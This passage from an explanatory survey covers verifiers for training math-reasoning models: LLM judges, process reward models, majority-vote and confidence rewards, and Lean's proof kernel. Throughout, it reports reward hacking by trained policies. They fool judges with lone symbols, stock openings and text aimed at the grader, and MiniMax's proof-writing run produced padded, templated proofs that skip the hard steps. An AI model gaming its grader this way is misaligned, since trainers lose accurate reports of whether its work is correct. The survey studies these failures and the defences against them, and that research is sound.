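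The pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but all the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with invented flaws.

### Which real flaw comes first

Real judges have many flaws at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They used judges that compared the policy's answer with a stored one, and tested 14 known kinds of bad output, including lone symbols, gibberish, stock opening phrases with no work after them, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and text written as if it were a message to the grader.

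For each kind they measured how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying the two by the number of outputs per training step gives what they call *exposure*, the number of rewards that a kind of output can expect to collect per step:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs of this kind × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of outputs and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1 (256 × 0.04 × 0.6). A pattern that appears in 1% of outputs and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. Training should therefore reinforce the first pattern more, even though the judge is better at catching it.

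The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produced these patterns on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses fell into any of the 14 groups. Lyu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on data that included the patterns in different amounts. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it the one the judge accepted most often. A pattern was typically rewarded a few hundred times before its use rose sharply.

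This helps explain why, in the comparison of answer verifiers, fine-tuning a small model made it more accurate on average but also led to a collapse in training. Lyu and colleagues tested the same model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made its worst flaws easier to trigger. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a stock opening phrase on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one.

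All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all outputs early in training, so a pattern that fooled them 60% of the time did far better than average. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the same pattern did no better than a genuine attempt. The advantage for an accepted exploit was also about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Problems that are hard for the policy are also where a learned verifier is most needed.

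Exposure predicts only how exploitation starts. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. A pattern that fools the judge more often can then overtake it. This happened in several runs, in as few as 10 steps.

Choosing the right judge can prevent this exploitation. xVerify, the model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A newer and larger model can still be vulnerable. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected almost all the patterns but accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted hardly any of the patterns.

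These results cover one small policy and patterns that other researchers had already found. Without the added fine-tuning data, no exploits appeared in 300 steps. A larger policy could produce exploits that aren't among the 14.

### Collapses with real judges

In other experiments, policies found the flaws without such help. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested general-purpose models as judges by giving them single symbols and stock opening phrases in place of solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. When the team trained a policy against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became one such phrase.

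Whether a run collapses can depend on chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), also described by Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained on MATH problems against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which took hold within about 170 steps, so a single run might not have revealed the problem. Chance probably matters because the first exploits are rare. At the natural rate that Lyu and colleagues measured, a policy would produce one such output every 35 steps or so, and the judge might reject it.

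Process reward models, which score each step, might seem harder to fool than a judge of the whole answer. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, tested what happens when such a model provides the entire reward. They multiplied its step scores to get one number per solution and trained two policies on MATH, with these results:

| Policy | Test | Reward from answer checker | Reward from step scores |
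|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | 71.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 39.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 61.7% | 61.0% |

The small policy's step scores rose quickly while its answers got no better. Its solutions typically had neatly numbered steps and a familiar layout, but a basic error somewhere in the middle. Training did little harm to the larger policy. It may have got high step scores by solving the problems, which would leave less to gain from imitating the look of a solution, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

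The inflated scores were specific to the model that gave them. On one set of problems, where only 1.7% of the answers were right, the solutions averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, an independent one. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from *Reward Under Attack* (2026), where rewording a policy's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model.

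### MiniMax's proof-writing run

Collapse into a single symbol is easy to notice, but a policy that writes long proofs can exploit its judge in ways that look like progress. The best-documented case comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happened and what the company changed, and a MiniMax blog post with the same title adds some figures. (A different team studied random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation*.)

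While developing its M2 series of models, MiniMax trained a policy to write olympiad proofs. A single model judged each proof against a marking scheme based on a reference solution. For several hundred iterations the scores improved and everything looked healthy. When the team examined the proofs, they had changed in four ways:

- They had grown from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. A longer proof is more likely to mention whatever the marking scheme asks for, and its gaps are harder to spot.
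- They followed a template. By the end, 70% to 80% had numbered step headings, a section called "Verification" and similar features. The share that opened with "We are given" went from 10% to 90%.
- They skipped the hard parts. Phrases such as "it can be shown" appeared exactly where the difficult argument should have been.
- They matched the tastes of that particular judge, in the phrasing it favoured and the errors it tended to overlook.

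MiniMax compared the training scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 with the independent scorer rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. This is a share of all proofs, unlike the FPR defined earlier, and it excludes proofs that the independent scorer gave about half credit.

The scores were less reliable for the proofs that scored highest. Published summaries of the paper describe a check of 30 proofs that had received full marks. An expert judge rated 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect, which would be 5, 15 and 10 proofs. The summaries don't explain how the team picked the 30, so the proportions may not hold for all proofs with full marks.

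A podcast about the paper, *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), gives two examples. One proof carefully worked through the cases for a tile that wasn't in the problem, and got full marks. The other was meant to show that the number 9 can't be written in a certain form, which a single multiplication shows is false. In place of both crucial steps, it had phrases like "plugging in leads to contradictions".

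Chen and colleagues conclude that a long training run with a single judge and a marking scheme will very probably end like this. They base this on one run, though other teams' results also support the conclusion.

### The layered verifier

For the next generation, M3, MiniMax built a verifier meant above all to avoid false positives. It drew on outside frontier models, because the company's own weren't yet good enough at judging proofs to follow DeepSeek's approach of training a grader. A proof now goes through four stages:

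1. Simple rules give 0 to empty proofs, repetitive text and anything over the length limit, before any judge sees it.
2. A model rewrites the proof in a standard form, removing stock openings, step headings and "Verification" sections, so that the template no longer earns anything.
3. Three judges score it. Two use a marking scheme, and one looks for errors without a scheme.
4. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

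The team also dropped groups of proofs that all got nearly the same score, because the differences were probably noise. They monitored nine signals during training, including length, stock openings, hand-waving phrases and the gap between training and test scores.

The lowest-score rule has the clearest cost. A correct proof now gets a high reward only if three judges recognise it, so the verifier rejects more correct proofs than any one judge would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but give no rate. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct proofs and wrongly accepts 20% of flawed ones, and that their errors are independent:

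| | One judge | Lowest of three |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs rejected | 10% | 27% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 20% | 0.8% |
| J | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Accepted proofs that are correct, if the policy succeeds half the time | 82% | 99% |
| Accepted proofs that are correct, if it succeeds 2% of the time | 8% | 65% |

Measured by J, the signal is about as strong as before, but on hard problems the rewarded proofs go from mostly wrong to mostly right. This assumes that the judges err independently, but judges tend to be fooled by the same proofs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If the three judges always made the same errors, taking the lowest score would change nothing. Requiring more judgments also means rejecting more correct proofs. The strict panel described earlier, which needed 16 perfect scores,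 rejected most of the proofs labelled correct.

Wrongly rejecting a correct proof can do more harm in training than in a test-time search. Chen and colleagues argue that the loss is small because a wrong rejection "usually only discards one candidate among many", which is true at test time. In training, the rejection also changes the policy. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct proofs and the verifier rejects one. With 0-or-1 rewards, the rejected proof gets a negative advantage, so training pushes the policy slightly away from a correct argument. If the wrongly rejected proofs share something, such as an unusual method, the policy could gradually stop using it. MiniMax scores proofs on a scale, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

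With an elaborate search at test time, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, above the gold-medal threshold for humans on both. Training with the layered verifier can therefore be part of a strong system, but these results don't show how much each layer contributed, because M3 also differed from M2 in its base model and other parts of its training. MiniMax acknowledges that the pipeline slows training noticeably.

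Another limitation is that MiniMax also used the layered verifier's verdicts to teach M3 to judge proofs and repair flawed ones. This keeps writing, checking and repair consistent, but an error that the verifier always misses can pass unnoticed through all three.

### Blocking known exploits

The simplest response to a discovered exploit is a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run. A different pattern took over, 10 steps later in one case and 20 in the other.

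Training the judge on its own mistakes works better. *AdvJudge-Zero* searched for outputs that fooled its judge, fine-tuned the judge to reject them, and then repeated the policy's training with the fine-tuned judge. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42 over ten seeds. None of the eight runs that had collapsed on two datasets collapsed again.

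But a new search against the hardened judges still found outputs that they wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. A policy would gain reward from using these only if the judge accepted its other outputs less often. On problems like Lyu's hard ones, where the judge accepted around 20% of other outputs, a policy might still increase its reward by using the most successful of them.

*One Token* hardened a judge by training it on solutions cut off after the opening and labelled as incorrect. The judge's acceptance rate for patterns known to fool judges fell to about 0.1%. The test used only fixed outputs, and nobody has reported training a policy against the hardened judge.

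A stronger judge may also be harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges on medical and scientific questions, where the reward depended on a list of criteria. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of frontier models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. Gupta and Joshi report that in the medical run with the weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy hadn't met grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with the stronger judge. Missed errors may matter more in mathematical proofs, because a single gap makes the whole proof wrong.

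### Retraining the verifier with the policy

If the verifier is fixed, the policy has as long as it needs to find a flaw in it. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep training the verifier while the policy learns. Their verifier scores a solution given the problem and a stored answer.

At each step, GRPO first updates the policy using those scores. The verifier is then trained on pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, to score the correct one higher. The correct solution is one that the policy generated and Math-Verify accepted. On Hong and colleagues' test set, 345 of the 360 solutions that Math-Verify accepted were correct. To produce the incorrect solution, another model rewrites the correct one so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the answer no longer matches the reference answer.

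They report that using this during training reduced reward hacking but raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by only 0.54%, so its main benefit is more stable training.

However, Cooper's verifier never trains on the exploits it wrongly accepts. Its incorrect examples are corrupted versions of good solutions, while the exploits in the experiments above were mostly empty or irrelevant text. If such exploits filled a whole group, Math-Verify would find no correct solution, and Cooper would skip the verifier's update for that problem when it was needed. Cooper also depends on an answer key, so protecting a verifier that grades proofs would require another source of reliable examples.

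### Using step scores only as a fallback

VeriGate keeps a process reward model but uses its step scores only when the answer checker rejects every solution in a group, a case from which the policy would normally learn nothing. If a group contains both accepted and rejected solutions, the checker alone determines the update, as in ordinary GRPO.

Even then, Agrawal and colleagues give each step the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, rather than combining the scores into one reward. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, they get 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation, so a step is reinforced if its sum is higher than average for that problem. A stylistic trick that raises every sum in the group by the same amount therefore gains nothing.

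Agrawal and colleagues' proof covers only changes that affect the whole group of solutions alike, so a trick that helps only some of them can still be rewarded. The sums also grow with the number of steps, so a policy could raise them by splitting its argument into more steps.

The restriction on when to use the scores seems to do most of the work. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

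| Source of reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of step scores, as a fallback | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate's sums, always | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate's sums, as a fallback | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over ordinary GRPO for this policy. This figure averages the relative gains on six benchmarks, and most of it comes from AMC, a set of school competition problems. The mean score rose from 24.8 to 27.8. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, it rose from 42.0 to 43.6.

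The two process reward models also gave VeriGate's solutions more similar scores. The model used in training scored them 0.20 and Math-Shepherd scored them 0.14, compared with 0.51 and 0.03 when step scores were the whole reward. So the policy had adapted less to the training model's scoring. It answered 1.6% of those problems correctly, no more than the policy trained on step scores alone.

Like Cooper, VeriGate needs an answer checker for most of its updates. Problems that ask for a proof would need a substitute for that checker.

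### Occasional checks by a trusted judge

If a reliable checker is impractical to use at every training step, a trainer can use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their planted triggers by switching to a perfect checker at regular intervals. For the flaws that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to bring the policy close to its normal accuracy, though it took longer to get there. For the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step.

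In most of these runs the policy still used the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted everything, so the advantages computed from its scores were all zero, and the policy learned only from the trusted steps. The occasional checks had in effect replaced the flawed checker instead of correcting it.

That works well if the trusted judge is a program that adds up decimals. Each of these runs had 500 steps with 256 outputs per step, so using the trusted judge on one step in ten required 12,800 reliable verdicts, and using it on one in two required 64,000. MiniMax and DeepSeek used human experts far less often than that. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.

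## Rewards from the model's own agreement or confidence

All the verifiers described so far depend on something outside the policy, such as a stored answer, an expert's marks or another model's judgment. Several teams have instead tried computing the reward from the policy's own outputs. They assume that a model is more likely to be right when it keeps reaching the same answer, or when it writes the answer with confidence.

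### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, do this for each question as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label.
3. Each solution gets 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
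4. GRPO updates the policy on 32 of the solutions. The next time the question comes up, the updated policy votes again.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes nearly the same loop under the name Self-Rewarded Training.

Suppose the right answer is 12 and the policy writes ten solutions. Five give 12, three give 10, one gives 7 and one gives 15. The most common answer is right, so the rewards are the same as those from an answer key. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

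On a harder problem, four solutions give 10, three give the correct answer, 12, and the others give 7, 9 and 15. The label is now 10, so the four solutions that match it get +1.22 and the other six, including the three correct ones, get −0.82. The update makes 10 more common, so 10 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

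### How 92% of rewards can be right when 37% of labels are

Even with the wrong label, three of the ten rewards in the second example were right, because the 7, the 9 and the 15 deserved their zeros. When the majority is wrong, the share of right rewards is

1 − m − c

where m is the share of solutions that give the majority answer and c is the share that are correct. Both can be small if the answers are scattered. If 10 comes up twice, 12 once, and the other seven solutions all give different answers, seven of the ten rewards are right.

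Zuo and colleagues found this pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were right even though only 37% of the labels were. This implies that about 87% of the rewards were right on the problems with wrong labels, so m and c together averaged only 13% on those problems. That is consistent with their finding that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the untrained model's answers.

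They argue that these "lucky hits" explain why the method works on hard problems. But 92% is only about five points above what a verifier would score by rejecting every attempt, since the untrained model gets about 87% of its attempts wrong. When the label is wrong, every correct solution gets a 0, and J, the measure of verifier quality used earlier, is negative for any problem with both correct and wrong solutions. The information about which answers are correct therefore has to come from the 37% of problems with right labels.

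### Gains on small test sets

The reported gains are large. The table shows accuracy before and after training on each test's own questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
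| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on AIME 2024 amounts to about eight of the test's 30 problems. This result is the most open to doubt, given the earlier evidence that the model had memorised test problems.

A better check is a test newer than the model. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was released before the 2025 AIME. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 6.4% to 15.6%, a larger gain than on AIME 2024 (18.1% to 20.0%). Memorised test problems therefore can't explain all the gains, but 9.2 points is only about three problems, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed at zero on the same test.

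Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. A model specialised in mathematics shouldn't fail three-quarters of the easiest problems, so before this training the model may often have kept writing after its answer or never boxed one.

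### Rewarding confidence

Unlike voting, which needs answers that a program can compare, a confidence reward needs only the probabilities the model assigns as it writes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. In the table, p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. H is the entropy of its prediction, which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token. D measures how far the prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely. The subscripts number the n tokens of the solution.

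| Reward | Formula | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | Solutions became too short |
| Average log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | Repetitive text |
| Negative entropy | −(H₁ + … + Hₙ) / n | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | (D₁ + … + Dₙ) / n | Slow decline |

A reward equal to the product of the token probabilities favors short solutions. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token solution gets 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes this preference, but the model can then raise its reward by repeating itself, because a phrase it has just written is easy to predict again.

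Self-certainty lasted longest of the four, but it can also collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that it did so after about 200 steps even with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, the only combination of model and subject where majority voting stayed stable.

### One model as solver and grader

The policy can also grade itself. It writes a solution, then is asked in a second prompt whether that solution is correct, and the reward is 1 if it answers "True". DeepSeek's self-assessment differed because the verifier behind it was trained on expert scores.

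He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 29, an answer such as 3 × 8 + 5 takes some searching to find but only one calculation to check. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting its own grading, then recovered and stayed above 50%. Accuracy kept rising and ended well above what an entropy reward achieved. A version of the model tuned to follow instructions went from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%, and it worked with both grading prompts tested, while the base model worked with only one.

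Countdown is close to an ideal case for self-grading because the model only has to check arithmetic. Checking a proof is much harder, and strong models accept many invalid proofs. A policy that grades its own proofs would also tend to miss the kinds of errors it makes when writing them.

### Collapse in longer training

Majority voting on a full training set works well at first. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's 17,000 problems, labels chosen by majority vote initially worked as well as the true labels, or better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of their own runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

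The majority reward measures only agreement, so a policy that answered "0" to every problem would receive the maximum reward. A policy that gets close to that state is hard to correct, because groups whose answers all agree provide no learning signal under GRPO.

Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Using more solutions brought the collapse sooner, even though more votes give a more reliable label, because they also strengthen the push towards the most common answer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even the most stable settings failed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes.

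*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same result with Qwen3-4B-Base, where the accuracy of the majority labels rose briefly and then fell to zero. The labels' accuracy kept rising in that experiment when they came from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of problems. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues found no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few dozen problems without changing how it handles others. If so, small test sets favour the method, and success on them is weak evidence that it would work on a large collection.

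One run used 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The labels stayed wrong throughout training, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. Correct labels can't explain these gains, which recall the dispute over random rewards.

How long a model trains before it collapses can help a developer choose a base model. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also gained more from training with true labels. The test uses 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training and needs no answer key.

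### Can a model learn anything new from itself?

Training on agreement makes the model more certain of what it already tends to answer. He and colleagues derive this for training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy. If the policy fully adapted to one round of votes, the odds of the majority answer would change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

If the factor is 2 and the majority answer starts at 40%, its share rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91% over four rounds. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, the policy ends up giving it every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. On four MATH problems that He et al. tracked, the leading answer started at 7% to 15% of the samples and passed 98% within 50 steps.

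They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

On this account, the best possible outcome would be a policy that always gives the untrained model's majority answer. But trained policies have done better than that. After majority-vote training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% with single attempts, while the untrained model got only 50.8% from a vote over 1,024 attempts. (He's team labels this test AIME 2024, but the scores match the AMC results in *TTRL*, so it was probably AMC.)

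Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the whole batch. All problems share the same parameters. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a problem's output comes from its own solutions, and the rest comes from the other problems. Right votes tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while wrong votes mostly cancel out because they push towards unrelated wrong answers.

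They compared the updates from majority labels with those from true labels on five models, scoring the match from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). After correction for sampling noise, the score was 1 within the margin of error. Randomly flipping about 20% of the true rewards left it at 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and flipping 31% that way cut it to −0.13. Whether errors have something in common therefore matters far more than how many there are.

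The benefit reached problems outside the training set. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This is good evidence of transfer between problems, but it doesn't show that the model can now solve problems it never solved before, because the right answer may already have been among the untrained model's 64 attempts.

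True labels still did better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for the model's own labels. The training runs used a single Qwen model and covered only 20 steps. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of successive steps had a slight common direction and built up a little faster than independent errors would. This buildup could become serious over hundreds of steps, so their results don't conflict with the collapses.

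### Problems lost behind a stable average

Average accuracy can rise even when the model gets worse on some problems. If accuracy goes from 60% to 100% on one problem and from 30% to 0% on another, the average rises from 45% to 50%, but the model no longer solves the second problem.

Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems through majority-vote training. Across three models, 44.5% of the problems were already solvable and stayed so, 21.6% got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The last figure leaves out partial improvements, so it slightly understates the gains. The damage varied widely between models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only 0.8% did for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them. Llama's overall accuracy still held steady or rose.

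The losses follow a pattern that is visible without an answer key. The majority answer to a contested problem keeps changing early in training, then settles. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the majority was still changing and 3.3% afterwards. Lin's team used this pattern as a warning sign in a method that weakens updates on unstable problems, gives a small reward to popular minority answers, and often skips problems that were contested and have since settled. Average accuracy over four tests was 29.2% for Llama, compared with 24.1% under ordinary majority voting, and 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 42.3%.

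Such safeguards can't distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that identifying a wrong majority is generally impossible without outside supervision.

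### Which problems deserve a true label

A modest amount of outside supervision may be enough to prevent collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that wrong labels were the main cause of collapse. Training became stable when they removed the problems where the model's majority answer was wrong. They then asked which problems a trainer should pay to label.

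True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the team chose the problems well, but not when it chose them at random. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 400 of 1,000 problems. If the team labels 200 problems chosen at random, about 120 of them will already have the right majority answer. The labels would correct only the other 80 or so, leaving about 320 wrong labels in training.

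The team's criterion is the *corrective advantage gap*, which measures how much a true label would change the update:

gap = √(sum of (A − Ã)² over all solutions)

A is a solution's advantage with the true label and à is its advantage with the majority label. In the first ten-sample example, the majority answer was right, so the gap is 0. In the second, four solutions gave the same wrong answer and only three were correct, so the gap is 5.5. If those four had still formed the majority but none of the ten solutions had been correct, the gap would be 3.2. True labels are therefore most valuable on problems where the policy sometimes produces the right answer but produces a wrong one more often.

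Computing the gap requires the true answer, so the comparison with random choice used information that a trainer wouldn't have. For practical use, Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on signals such as the spread of answers and the length of solutions. One predicts whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates the gap when that answer is probably wrong. The trainer keeps the majority labels that look reliable, gets true labels for the problems with the largest estimated gaps, and drops the rest. With a 20% labeling budget, this beat ordinary majority voting across several models and came much closer to the results of training with all the true labels.

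It is less clear how much the majority labels contributed, because training only on the problems chosen by their true gap also gave strong gains.

The outside check can also be a program. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives solutions that pass a software tool's check more weight in the vote, and Lean can also confirm a majority answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed the tool check were correct, but the weighted vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every solution that failed the check made results worse.

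## What a formal proof checker certifies, and how the check has failed

Voting and confidence rewards fail when a policy is consistently wrong, and learned verifiers fail when a wrong proof looks convincing. A proof checker avoids both problems by testing every step against fixed rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking that many steps by hand is impractical, so people use programs such as Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq and Lean.

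Lean is the most popular of these among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft in 2013. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, and anyone writing a new proof can cite any of them instead of proving it again.

### From text to an accepted theorem

The following is a complete theorem in Lean. It states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

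```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two arbitrary propositions, and gives the formal statement, in which ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". The proof comes after the word `by`.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". A proof of p ∧ q is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of an implication is a function that turns any proof of the first statement into a proof of the second. Lean therefore checks a proof by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement.

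The commands after `by` are *tactics*, small programs that build this object:

1. `intro h` assumes a proof of p ∧ q and names it h. The remaining goal is q ∧ p.
2. `constructor` splits that goal into two, q and p.
3. `exact h.2` supplies the second half of h, a proof of q, and `exact h.1` supplies the first half, a proof of p.

The result is a *proof term*, which contains the whole argument:

`fun h => And.intro h.2 h.1`

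Lean passes this term to the kernel, where `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B. The two parts here prove q and p, so together they prove q ∧ p. The whole function therefore has the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it. If a faulty tactic had put h.1 first, the kernel would have computed the type p ∧ q → p ∧ q and rejected the proof.

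The kernel also does calculations. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* show that a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can have a very short term, because the kernel checks it mainly by evaluating the claim and getting "true". A short proof can therefore take a lot of checking, and the kernel's arithmetic has to be right.

### Why an unreliable author does no harm

In *Lecture 14*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare a proof term to a cryptographic certificate, which one party may produce by any means and another can check. Lean's official kernel, which checks proof terms, has about 8,000 lines of code. The tactics, the automation and any language model that writes proofs are outside it. If the kernel is *sound*, meaning that it accepts only proofs that follow from the rules and axioms, a model can submit any number of nonsensical proofs and waste only computing time.

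A sound kernel has a false-positive rate of zero, if "correct" means that the proof establishes the formal statement. Every proof rewarded in training is therefore correct, even on hard problems, where most of the rewards would go to wrong solutions if the false-positive rate were even slightly above zero. The habits that raised scores in MiniMax's run, such as numbered headings and a "Verification" section, do not increase the reward from a kernel.

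False negatives remain possible. The kernel rejects a proof with a small gap, even one a mathematician would fill without noticing. A valid proof could also, in principle, fail only because it exceeds a resource limit. According to The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel now by default does not compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB.

### Axioms and "sorry"

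A proof has to start from something, and nearly all mathematics in Lean starts from the same three axioms in addition to the kernel's rules:

- *Propositional extensionality* makes two statements equal if each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
- *Quotient soundness* lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. For example, they can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, where (2, 5) and (3, 6) both represent −3.
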